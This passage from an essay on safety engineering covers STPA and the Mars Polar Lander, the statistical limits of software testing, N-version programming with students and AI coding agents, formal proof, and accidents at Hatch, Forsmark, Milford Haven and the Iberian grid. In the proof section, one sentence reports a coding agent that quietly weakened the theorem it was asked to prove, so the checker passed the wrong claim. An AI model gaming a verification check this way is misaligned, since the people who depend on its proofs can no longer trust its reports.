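Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command. The software would stop the engines above the ground if its model wrongly showed a touchdown. One possible cause is a sensor stuck in the contact position, but the designers had tested this case, and the software correctly ignored the sensor. A brief false signal might also leave a stored result behind, a case nobody had tested. Electrical noise might imitate contact too, since JPL found that the sensor design had no electrical filtering.

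The second of these scenarios leads to the constraint that the software must not stop the engines unless a working sensor gives two consecutive contact readings after the radar has detected an altitude of 40 metres. Engineers on the next lander project corrected the fault with one line of code, which cleared the stored result before the software evaluated each new reading. That line would have prevented a false signal at 1,500 metres from stopping the engines at 40 metres.

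The constraint does not deal with electrical noise below 40 metres. One remedy would have been for the software to ignore any contact signal for the first three seconds below that height, because the lander, moving at 13 metres a second and slowing, needed at least that long to reach the ground. This would have worked only if the radar was right. STPA directs an engineer's attention to the scenario, but the engineer still has to think of the remedy.

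### Giving the proof something to prove

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues use STPA alongside formal verification, to find the requirements that a proof should cover. Analysts list combinations of values in the controller's process model and, for each one, ask whether giving or withholding a command would be hazardous. Engineers translate the answers into formal logic, then search for violations with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach. If the checker finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

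A search of this kind could have caught the lander's fault. A checker that allowed the leg signals to come and go at any time would have found the sequence in which the legs briefly signal contact, the signal stops, the lander reaches 40 metres and the engine shuts down. It would have found this even if nobody using it knew that unfolding legs produce false signals. But it would have reported an error only if someone had supplied the constraint about when the readings must occur. It might have found nothing wrong if it had only the written software specification to check against.

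### Alternatives to backups

When system safety engineers find a hazard, they generally prefer to remove it altogether. If they can't, they try to make it less likely, and then to limit the harm it can do. Leveson and colleagues rank backups low because a backup leaves the hazard in place.

The lander's designers could have removed the hazard of a false touchdown by waiting to read the leg sensors until 40 metres above the surface, when the false signals were over. JPL thought in hindsight that this would have been better. The designers had started the readings earlier to keep the processor's load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions.

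An interlock can enforce a constraint even if no one remembers it. For example, a switch on the door of a high-voltage cabinet can cut the power whenever the door opens. The lander's 40-metre limit was a software interlock. It blocked the shutdown command above that height but did not clear the false result stored in memory.

Engineers can also loosen the coupling between parts. The lander's parts were very tightly coupled because the 50-millisecond limit left no time to compare readings from different instruments. A craft with a wider stance might have tolerated a slower shutdown, though it would have been heavier and taken up more space.

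Designers can also make a system fail into a safe state, as the oversensitive railway signal does, but only where such a state exists. The lander had none during its final descent, since it would fall if the engines stopped and might tip over if they continued after touchdown. Aircraft in flight have a similar problem, which is one reason their designers still rely on backups.

The lander's backup sensors show why the ranking makes sense. Any of the three leg sensors could stop the engines, so one dead sensor would have done no harm, but a false touchdown signal from any of them could also stop the engines too early. Requiring two legs to agree would not have solved this, because the legs shared a cause of false signals. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a vacuum chamber at temperatures like those on Mars. JPL judged that the signal from one leg would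 have caused a premature shutdown in the first test, and the signals from two legs in the second. A majority vote would therefore have failed in the second test. It might also have delayed the shutdown on sloping ground, where one leg touches first.

The lander also carried backup equipment for receiving commands, and the software was supposed to switch to it if no command arrived for a set time. After landing, however, the software would not run this countdown until it had received a command, so if the main receiver had failed during the descent, the countdown could never have led to a switch. A separate timed sequence would have made the switch in some cases. JPL thought a failed receiver was unlikely to have caused the loss, but a small mistake like this in managing a backup can make it useless in the very situation it was meant for.

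### Does STPA find what other methods miss?

Engineers had analysed hazards systematically for decades before STPA. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and work back through the combinations of failures and conditions that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with each part, list the ways it could fail, and trace the consequences. Leveson argues that both methods suit simpler machines, because engineers using them concentrate on failures and can easily overlook bad interactions between parts that are working correctly. In her 2011 book, she claimed that experience had shown her own approach to be "more effective, less expensive, and easier to use".

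Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested the three methods with 21 University of Stuttgart students who had little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of possible collisions. For each task, they received two hours of training and had two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

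| Method | Share of all listed requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA scored highest on both measures of effectiveness, and the differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.001 against fault trees and 0.021 against FMEA. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.) STPA also took significantly longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand, though they rated STPA more applicable to the task than FMEA.

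The result is less impressive than it first appears. Each figure in the table averages only three group reports. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added the three lists together without removing duplicates, unless no requirement appeared on more than one list. If they did, the column shows how much each method led students to write, but does not show whether STPA revealed requirements that the other methods missed. The experiment also did not compare the lists with an independent record of each system's real hazards.

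The extra time explains part of STPA's lead. Students using STPA produced about 23% of all the listed requirements per hour of work, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. But the STPA groups used almost all of their two hours and might have found more requirements if they'd had longer.

The second column is more relevant to the question because it counts different types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. In that column, STPA had only a small advantage over FMEA. The types came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also had an interest in STPA, since they developed software tools for it and published with Leveson in the same year. The experiment modestly supports the claim that STPA is more effective, at least for beginners, but does not support the claim that it is cheaper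 or easier.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a 2014 study in which Leveson and her colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of ARP 4761, the aviation industry's standard safety assessment process. Leveson's team reported that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, especially those involving software, people and operations. This is the kind of evidence the claim needs, but Leveson invented STPA, and the study covers only one system.

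The Mars Polar Lander offers some evidence on the other side. After losing the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to examine the coming landing. According to JPL, their fault tree included a premature trigger of a touchdown sensor, the probable cause of the lander's loss. So the older method had found the danger before the landing, but the experts dismissed it because the description they received of the software's design and testing raised no concerns.

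STPA might have led them to ask how a false touchdown could enter the software's memory and stay there. But if they had relied on the same description, they could have got the same reassuring answer. Engineers found the fault by accident while testing the next lander. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go when he noticed his mistake, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway.

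### Skill, completeness and added complexity

STPA depends heavily on the people who use it. Diemert and Weber, who favour the method, warn that analysts who apply it blindly to systems that change their own behaviour may produce an inadequate analysis. They propose a standard diagram and a list of conditions to consider for such systems. This should help beginners, but it also means the general method needs specialist knowledge from elsewhere. The Stuttgart experiment can't show how much results vary between analysts, because only one group applied each method to each system.

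The method also doesn't show that a list of hazards is complete. In the third step, a team can answer every question about the commands in its diagram, which comes to 200 questions for a system with 50 commands. But the team won't consider a command that is missing from the diagram, and the search for scenarios in the fourth step has no natural end.

Two teams working separately could at least estimate how many scenarios they had missed. Suppose one finds 40 scenarios and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The first team has then found 20 of the second team's 30 scenarios, or two thirds. If it has also found two thirds of all the scenarios, there are about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The number missed is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, as Downer's examples of redundant software suggest.

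Perrow's objection that safety measures make systems more complicated also applies to STPA. A new constraint may need another sensor, software variable and check, each of which can interact with the rest of the system. On the lander, the rule that kept the processor's workload constant came from a lesson learned on earlier missions. It solved one problem but helped create another by leading the designers to read the leg sensors long before the readings could be useful.

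Leveson can reply that many constraints need no extra machinery. The fix to the lander's software was one line of code, and delaying the readings would have removed a source of error. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues add that engineers can repeat STPA until the design is settled, checking each new control for the hazards it brings. Repeating the analysis answers Perrow's objection in principle, but it takes time and experienced staff, and the Mars Polar Lander project was short of both.

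## Can anyone show that a machine is always correct?

People who argue about what correct parts would achieve assume that somebody knows which parts are correct. Engineers usually base their belief that a part is correct on tests, agreement between programs written by different people, or proof.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a program runs for T hours in realistic conditions without failing. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of such a run is e^(−λT). Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a claim of at most one failure in about 330 hours.

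The best-known target for critical systems, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that figure, a single machine would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. An airliner has many critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even one that only just met the target would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

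In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With one specimen on test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 specimens it would take 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten. They concluded that testing cannot measure such reliability.

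Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Someone who needs to be confident of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must therefore have been more or less confident before the test began.

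Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because testers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

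### A record from another setting

All of this assumes that the test conditions match the conditions in service. A program's failure rate depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

If a program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, it might then move to a new job where 1% of the hours bring inputs that never occurred in the old one. The record still limits the failure rate in the other 99% to about three in 10,000 hours. But it doesn't rule out a failure in every unfamiliar hour, which would be one hour in a hundred overall.

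Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight after its guidance computer and the backup both shut down. Leveson writes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that engineers had reused the guidance software from Ariane 4, including an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after takeoff. Ariane 4 had not strictly needed it either, but the engineers kept it for "commonality".

On Ariane 5, this unneeded function received a value that its designers had not expected. They had planned only for random hardware faults, so the computer shut down and handed over to its backup, which is a reasonable response to such faults. But the backup received the same value and also shut down.

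Leveson says that the components met their specified requirements. She reports that the official inquiry blamed errors in the software's specification and design. Both can be true if the specification was wrong for Ariane 5. No number of Ariane 4 flights could show how the software would handle values that Ariane 4 never produced. The inquiry criticised the project for assuming that software is correct until someone shows that it is faulty, and thought it more realistic to assume that software is faulty until someone shows that it is correct.

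A single number can change the setting too. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant for a filter in the flight software. The program office had described that software as "mature, stable", and since 1994 it had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing. On the launch pad, the software reported a roll rate of zero when it should have registered the Earth's rotation, but nobody had the job of checking.

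### Programs that agree

If one program's record can't provide enough evidence, engineers might check several programs against one another. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that the majority give. Some engineers proposed using the same idea for testing, because working out the right answers to millions of test cases by hand is impractical. If two separately written programs agree on every case, perhaps both are right. Both uses depend on the programmers not making the same mistakes.

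*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

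Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases, a tenth of the number observed. Every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

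Programmers can work without any contact and still produce failures that coincide, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on one in ten of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Then:

P(one program fails) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

P(two programs both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

If the failures were independent, the second figure would be 0.001², or one in a million. The real figure is a hundred times higher, though neither programmer influenced the other.

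The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's originators, and some of his former students called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and said that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, while those in one of the critics' experiments had failed on 27%, though they admitted that the critics' test cases may have been unusually difficult. They explained that the 200 acceptance tests were in addition to the students' own testing. They also found no sign that the critics' later experiment had tested independence. A NASA study, whose team included one of the critics, had tested it with 20 programs from four universities. That study used development methods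 closer to the critics' and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs failed, even if the wrong answers differed. Another critic's objection was that the system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has failed too. That is fair for a flight computer that must keep an aircraft in the air, but the objection deserves more weight than they gave it. Their own 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Disagreement there only delays trains, and the danger is that both programs give the same wrong answer.

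Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, not that voting is useless. About four-fifths of the individual failures in their experiment happened when every other program was right, so a vote would have corrected them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students, using the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had thought the specification clear, and blamed its readers' weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis. On either explanation, the programs had errors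 in common because they were all written to solve the same problem.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible team of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average and a team of three 131 times, which they consider strong evidence that voting is useful. But 11,844 of the 17,296 teams never failed, and the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. A buyer who picked a team at random would have about a two in three chance of getting one that never failed, and a one in three chance of getting one that was, on average, no more reliable than a single program.

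A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

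Experiments like these can refute independence in fairly unreliable programs, but they can't establish it in programs that almost never fail, as Butler and Finelli show with an example. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually do so once in ten million. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the programs were independent when the risk of joint failure was a thousand times what they believed.

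### How much to trust a proof

This arithmetic does not apply to a proof, because a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those that might occur only once in a million years. Littlewood and Strigini raise two difficulties with relying on a proof.

The proof may contain a mistake. If it does, the engineers know nothing about the program's real failure rate. Machines that check each step of a proof have reduced this danger since 1993, but a checker can still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Paraskevopoulou found this when her coding agent quietly weakened the statement it had to prove.

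A method's good track record gives only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and we had no prior opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the chance of failure is still about 8%. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take 998 successes in a row. The formula treats all projects as alike, and people who know why a method works can reasonably start with more confidence than it allows. But that confidence should rest on data. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

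They also argued that proof supports a different kind of claim from testing. A clean test supports a low failure rate, whereas a proof supports some probability that the program has no faults at all. They see a use for this in systems with two unlike channels. Suppose a complicated program fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers back it up with a much simpler program that they have proved correct. They allow a 1% chance that the proof or the program is flawed. In the worst case, a flawed backup would fail every time the main program did. Both would then fail with probability

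0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Hard inputs don't spoil this multiplication as they do for two ordinary programs, because a perfect program handles the hard inputs too. It does go wrong if one misunderstanding of the plant lies behind both specifications. The backup would then be perfect according to its specification and would fail alongside the main program.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

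The other, more fundamental difficulty is that a proof is about a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers who build bridges or boilers allow for such mismatches by making everything stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can say in general what it would mean to make a program 50% stronger.

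Proof can sometimes cover events that nobody foresaw. If engineers had tried to prove the Ariane 5 software correct for every possible input value, the attempt would have failed at the value that shut down the computers. If they had assumed the range of values from Ariane 4, the proof could have succeeded and the rocket would still have been lost. Engineers don't need to predict which values will occur, but they do have to include the quantity in the description used in the proof and avoid assuming too much about it.

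This approach is limited because engineers can prove less when they make fewer assumptions. If the description allows operators to press any button at any moment, the engineers may find that no program can keep the plant safe, and they will have to assume that operators follow some procedure. The proof then holds only while the operators follow it.

The SOHO solar observatory shows how an assumption about operators can fail. The spacecraft had completed its planned two years of work when ground staff lost contact with it on 25 June 1998. According to Leveson, the operations team had rewritten its procedures to save money, reduce interruptions to the science and spare the gyroscopes. In its emergency mode, the spacecraft turned towards the Sun and waited for commands from the ground, and the designers had allowed operators time to think before acting. The operators had recovered it from this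 mode before and were confident they could do it again, so they did not take that time. Their haste and errors in the new procedures led to a four-month loss of contact. A proof about the onboard software could have included the assumption that operators would use the time allowed, but could not have ensured that they did.

Even where the people behave as expected, someone has to decide what the machine is for. Littlewood and Strigini mention a computer that warns operators of danger. Its effect on safety depends on how often it misses a danger or raises a false alarm, and on the display and the operators' training. A proof that it sounds whenever its rule is met leaves out most of this. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to state exactly what they claim, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. By that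 standard, nobody can check a claim that a machine is "always correct" until it specifies which properties and conditions it covers.

It is harder to say how many accidents begin in the specification. Leveson writes that in most of the five spacecraft losses she studied, the software or hardware worked as specified. Her accounts clearly support this for Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a file on the ground used English units instead of metric ones, and the Titan rocket was lost because of the mistyped constant. Whether a part failed in those two cases depends on whether a program's data counts as part of the program. Leveson also chose accidents that involved software, so even an exact count would not give the share of all accidents that begin in the specification.

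### How regulators act on the doubt

Regulators have to approve systems without proof that they are always correct. The British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 did not allow a safety case to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however strong the evidence.

A reactor protection system acts only when something has gone wrong, so its testers can simulate one emergency after another without waiting through the years between them. The 95% rule then applies to demands instead of hours. The table gives the number of clean tests needed for the guideline and for two requirements that Littlewood and Strigini report in 2011, with the time they would take at an illustrative rate of one a minute:

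| Requirement | Chance of failure per demand | Clean tests needed | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for software in the guidelines | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Protection system at Sizewell B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 57 years |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The ceiling is thus close to what a determined tester could demonstrate. It also affects the plant's design, because if software can contribute no more than a factor of 10,000, a protection system that has to reach one in ten million must get the remaining factor of 1,000 from something else. A second copy of the same program would not help, because it would fail on the same inputs. A second program that another team wrote to the same specification would help less than its own failure rate suggests, for the reasons the students' programs illustrate.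 Littlewood and Strigini therefore see the ceiling as a return to the older practice of using separate safety mechanisms. Those mechanisms can still share a cause of failure, so the designers have to justify that factor of 1,000 too.

Faster computers have since made the larger numbers of tests more practical, because engineers can run many simulated emergencies at once. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this, but warned that after 30 million clean tests, the most likely mistake may be in the simulator or in the program that judges the answers. They also denied having proposed a fixed limit for all software. In their view, the limit for a protection system with a few lines of code differs from the limit for a national air traffic control system, and engineers who expect to need evidence can design a system that makes it easier to collect.

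Civil aviation's software guidance, by contrast, gave no figure for the probability of software errors, because the available methods could not justify one. It prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the position as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and then certifying the aircraft by some other, insufficient method. They later acknowledged that some readers thought this a caricature. Other readers concluded from their work that aviation was right not to ask for a figure that nobody can demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but recognises elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate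 very high reliability.

The good safety record of modern airliners doesn't necessarily vindicate the aviation approach, because it accumulated after regulators had approved the aircraft, and people had to fly in them to produce it. A good record can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met their target of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

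Littlewood and Strigini would rather regulators state both a claim and how confident they are in it. If the evidence gathered before a system enters service supports only a weaker figure than the one required, a regulator can refuse approval or openly accept the higher risk for the system's first years. Littlewood and Strigini consider the second choice legitimate, but say it is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

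## How often do accidents happen without a broken part?

Better evidence that parts are correct helps most if faulty parts cause most accidents. It cannot prevent accidents in which every part met its specification, and the four schools disagree about how common those are. Advocates of correct components think they are a small share of all accidents, which better specifications will shrink further. Leveson thinks such accidents have become a main danger in complex systems.

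Even a single event can be hard to place. Four of them, from two nuclear plants, a refinery and an electricity grid, show why.

### Hatch, 2008

On 7 March 2008 the second reactor at the Hatch nuclear power station in Georgia shut itself down from full power. Three months later, Krebs (2008) reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the shutdown came just after an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network. According to Krebs, the computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. In the usual account, the update reset data on the control system, and the plant lost 48 hours of production.

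Most accounts repeat that newspaper story. The plant's operator had already described what happened to the water in a notice sent to the regulator within three hours and printed in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008). The reactor lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that boils away. When the level fell to 3 inches above the zero mark on the instruments, the protection system shut the reactor down. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero, still some 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Two emergency systems had started automatically at 35 inches below zero, and they restored the level. One of them, the high-pressure coolant injection system, delivered an unsteady flow until the operators took manual control. According to the notice, everything else worked as required, and the cause of the lost feedwater was still under investigation.

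The water really was falling, so the protection system was right to act. If Krebs's account is correct, the update also worked as intended, since it made the two sets of data match. The problem was that a computer with no part in running the reactor could overwrite data that the reactor's controls depended on. A contract between the two systems could have prevented this, but only if someone had first thought of the business computer as part of the plant.

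Hatch is a good candidate for an event that began without a broken part, but the link between the update and the feedwater comes from a journalist's account of a later report to the regulator. The plant's defences may also have been flawed. The NRC recorded a violation with the same date, for an inadequate response to water-contaminated oil that made the high-pressure injection system unavailable. The shared date suggests a connection with the unsteady flow but doesn't prove one.

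### Forsmark, 2006

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit occurred in the 400-kilovolt switchyard outside reactor 1 at Forsmark, in Sweden. The reactor had four separate emergency power systems, each able to supply half of what the plant needed. Each system had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply, a battery-backed unit that supplies power during short interruptions. One converter in the unit turns alternating current into direct current to charge the battery, and another turns direct current back into alternating current for the plant's equipment.

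The disturbance from the short circuit reached all four units, and two of them cut out. The European Nuclear Society explains that in those two, the internal protection disconnected the outgoing converter before the protection on the incoming one acted. The order matters because the battery can keep supplying the plant if only the incoming converter disconnects, but not if the outgoing one does.

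The diesel generators in the same two trains should then have taken over. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the devices that measured their speed drew power from the units that had just cut out, so the diesels did not take over automatically. Two of the four divisions of an internal grid had no power for about 22 minutes, until staff reconnected them by hand. Meanwhile, the staff had lost many of their readings because the displays depended on the same two trains, according to the official event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation.

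Some parts had failed. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the plant's owner, Vattenfall, concluded that protection in the switchyard did not work as specified, which made the disturbance larger than expected. A second device should have disconnected the main generator when the turbine slowed down, bringing in an alternative 70-kilovolt supply, but it did not act in time. The European Nuclear Society says the device was installed with the electrical phases in the wrong order, while Vattenfall called the fault a design error.

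It is harder to say whether the two power supplies failed. Protection is meant to disconnect a converter during an overvoltage, and the weakness lay in which device acted first. But *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), a review from the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, says it is reasonable to expect such a unit to ride through a fault of this kind. It adds that the manufacturer's report did not fully explain why two of the four had not. Two working trains were just enough, and without a full explanation nobody could be sure that a similar fault would disable only two.

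The core stayed well cooled, and *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), from the Swedish regulator SKI, reports no release of radioactive material. The event would have rated level 1 on the international scale of nuclear events, but the common-cause failure raised it to level 2. SKI's conditions for a restart, published by the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006), required the owner to make the battery-backed network withstand larger disturbances, secure the power supply from the diesels, and keep the control room displays working when power was lost. These conditions mostly changed what the equipment had to do, so repairing it to its old specification would not have met them. This suggests that SKI considered the specification inadequate. *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011), from the Nuclear Energy Agency,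 adds that the weaknesses could be generic, so other plants with no broken parts might have had them.

### Milford Haven, 1994

The third event began on the morning of 24 July 1994, when a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down every unit except the catalytic cracker. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a note from the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, describes what followed. An alarm for a low liquid level led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, although the control room display showed it as open. The liquid had no way out, and over the next few hours several columns and vessels overfilled. Hydrocarbons eventually escaped and exploded with the force of four tonnes of high explosive, injuring 26 people. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that only fortunate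 coincidences prevented deaths.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven was a component failure accident, because it would not have happened if a valve had opened on command. But *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The operators had no overview of the process on their screens and got too many alarms to respond well.

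HSE complained about the number of alarms, and true alarms can overwhelm an operator as easily as false ones. Suppose an alarm sounds every 10 seconds and the operator needs 30 seconds to deal with each. After ten minutes, 60 have sounded and 40 are still waiting, and the one that matters may be among them. Better sensors would remove only the false alarms. IChemE's *Milford Haven Incident Summary* recommends limiting the total to what one operator can monitor. That limit applies to the whole set of alarms, so it can't be checked one alarm at a time.

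The accident started with a stuck valve but developed over hours, and comparing the liquid going into a vessel with the liquid coming out would have exposed the problem at any point. At Three Mile Island, too, a valve was not in the position the crew inferred from its display.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, and the whole sequence took less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, Digital Substation reports. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, with chairs from two unaffected operators, published its final report in March 2026.

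According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, the panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout of 28 April 2025. They included oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output, and generators that disconnected, and none was enough alone. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe's grid in which generators disconnected one after another while the voltage rose.

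Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment, but this can raise the voltage for the rest of the grid. In an invented example, four solar plants are set to disconnect when the voltage reaches 110%, 111%, 112% and 113% of normal, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 percentage points. A disturbance brings the voltage to 110%. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 111.5%, so the second disconnects too, which raises it to 113%. The last two then disconnect together. The protection at all four plants worked exactly as set, and the grid lost all of them. If the first plant had been set to disconnect at 110.5%, none of them would have disconnected.

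Of the real disconnections, those of rooftop solar most clearly followed their settings. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* quotes the panel's finding that rooftop units disconnected "by activation of inverter protection". (An inverter converts a solar panel's direct current for the grid.) A news report reposted as World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* adds that small units were sensitive to high voltage even while the voltage on the transmission grid was within acceptable limits. An inverter measures the voltage at the house, which can exceed the inverter's limit while the transmission voltage stays within its own.

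It is less clear whether the larger plants behaved correctly. Around 930 megawatts of wind and solar generation in five provinces disconnected in about one second. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that overvoltage protection caused some of these disconnections, but that the panel did not know the cause of most of them when it published its factual report in October 2025. A disconnection by overvoltage protection also doesn't prove that the plant behaved correctly, because the device may have obeyed a setting that was lower than the grid's rules allow. The panel assessed both the generators' protection settings and their contribution to voltage control, according to the ENTSO-E text quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026).

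The grid's last defence, automatic load shedding, also worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding cuts off customers to restore the balance when too little power is coming in, but the problem here was high voltage. If anything, cutting off customers makes high voltage worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage.

Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which had taken part in the investigation, denied wrongdoing. Both statements could be true if every party met its own obligations but those obligations were not enough to keep the grid stable. However, the factual report leaves so many disconnections unexplained that claiming every device behaved correctly would go well beyond the evidence.

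### Three clerks

Imagine three clerks who must enter each of the four events under "broken part" or "interaction".

The first looks for any part that didn't meet its specification. She classifies Milford Haven under broken parts because of the valve, and Forsmark under the same heading because of the switchyard protection. She classifies Hatch under interaction if Krebs is right, and leaves the blackout undecided.

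The second question is whether the hazard would have remained after someone repaired whatever was broken. At Forsmark, another large disturbance, perhaps from lightning, could have disabled the same power supplies. At Milford Haven, operators would have faced the next blockage with the same screens and the same flood of alarms. He classifies all four cases under interaction.

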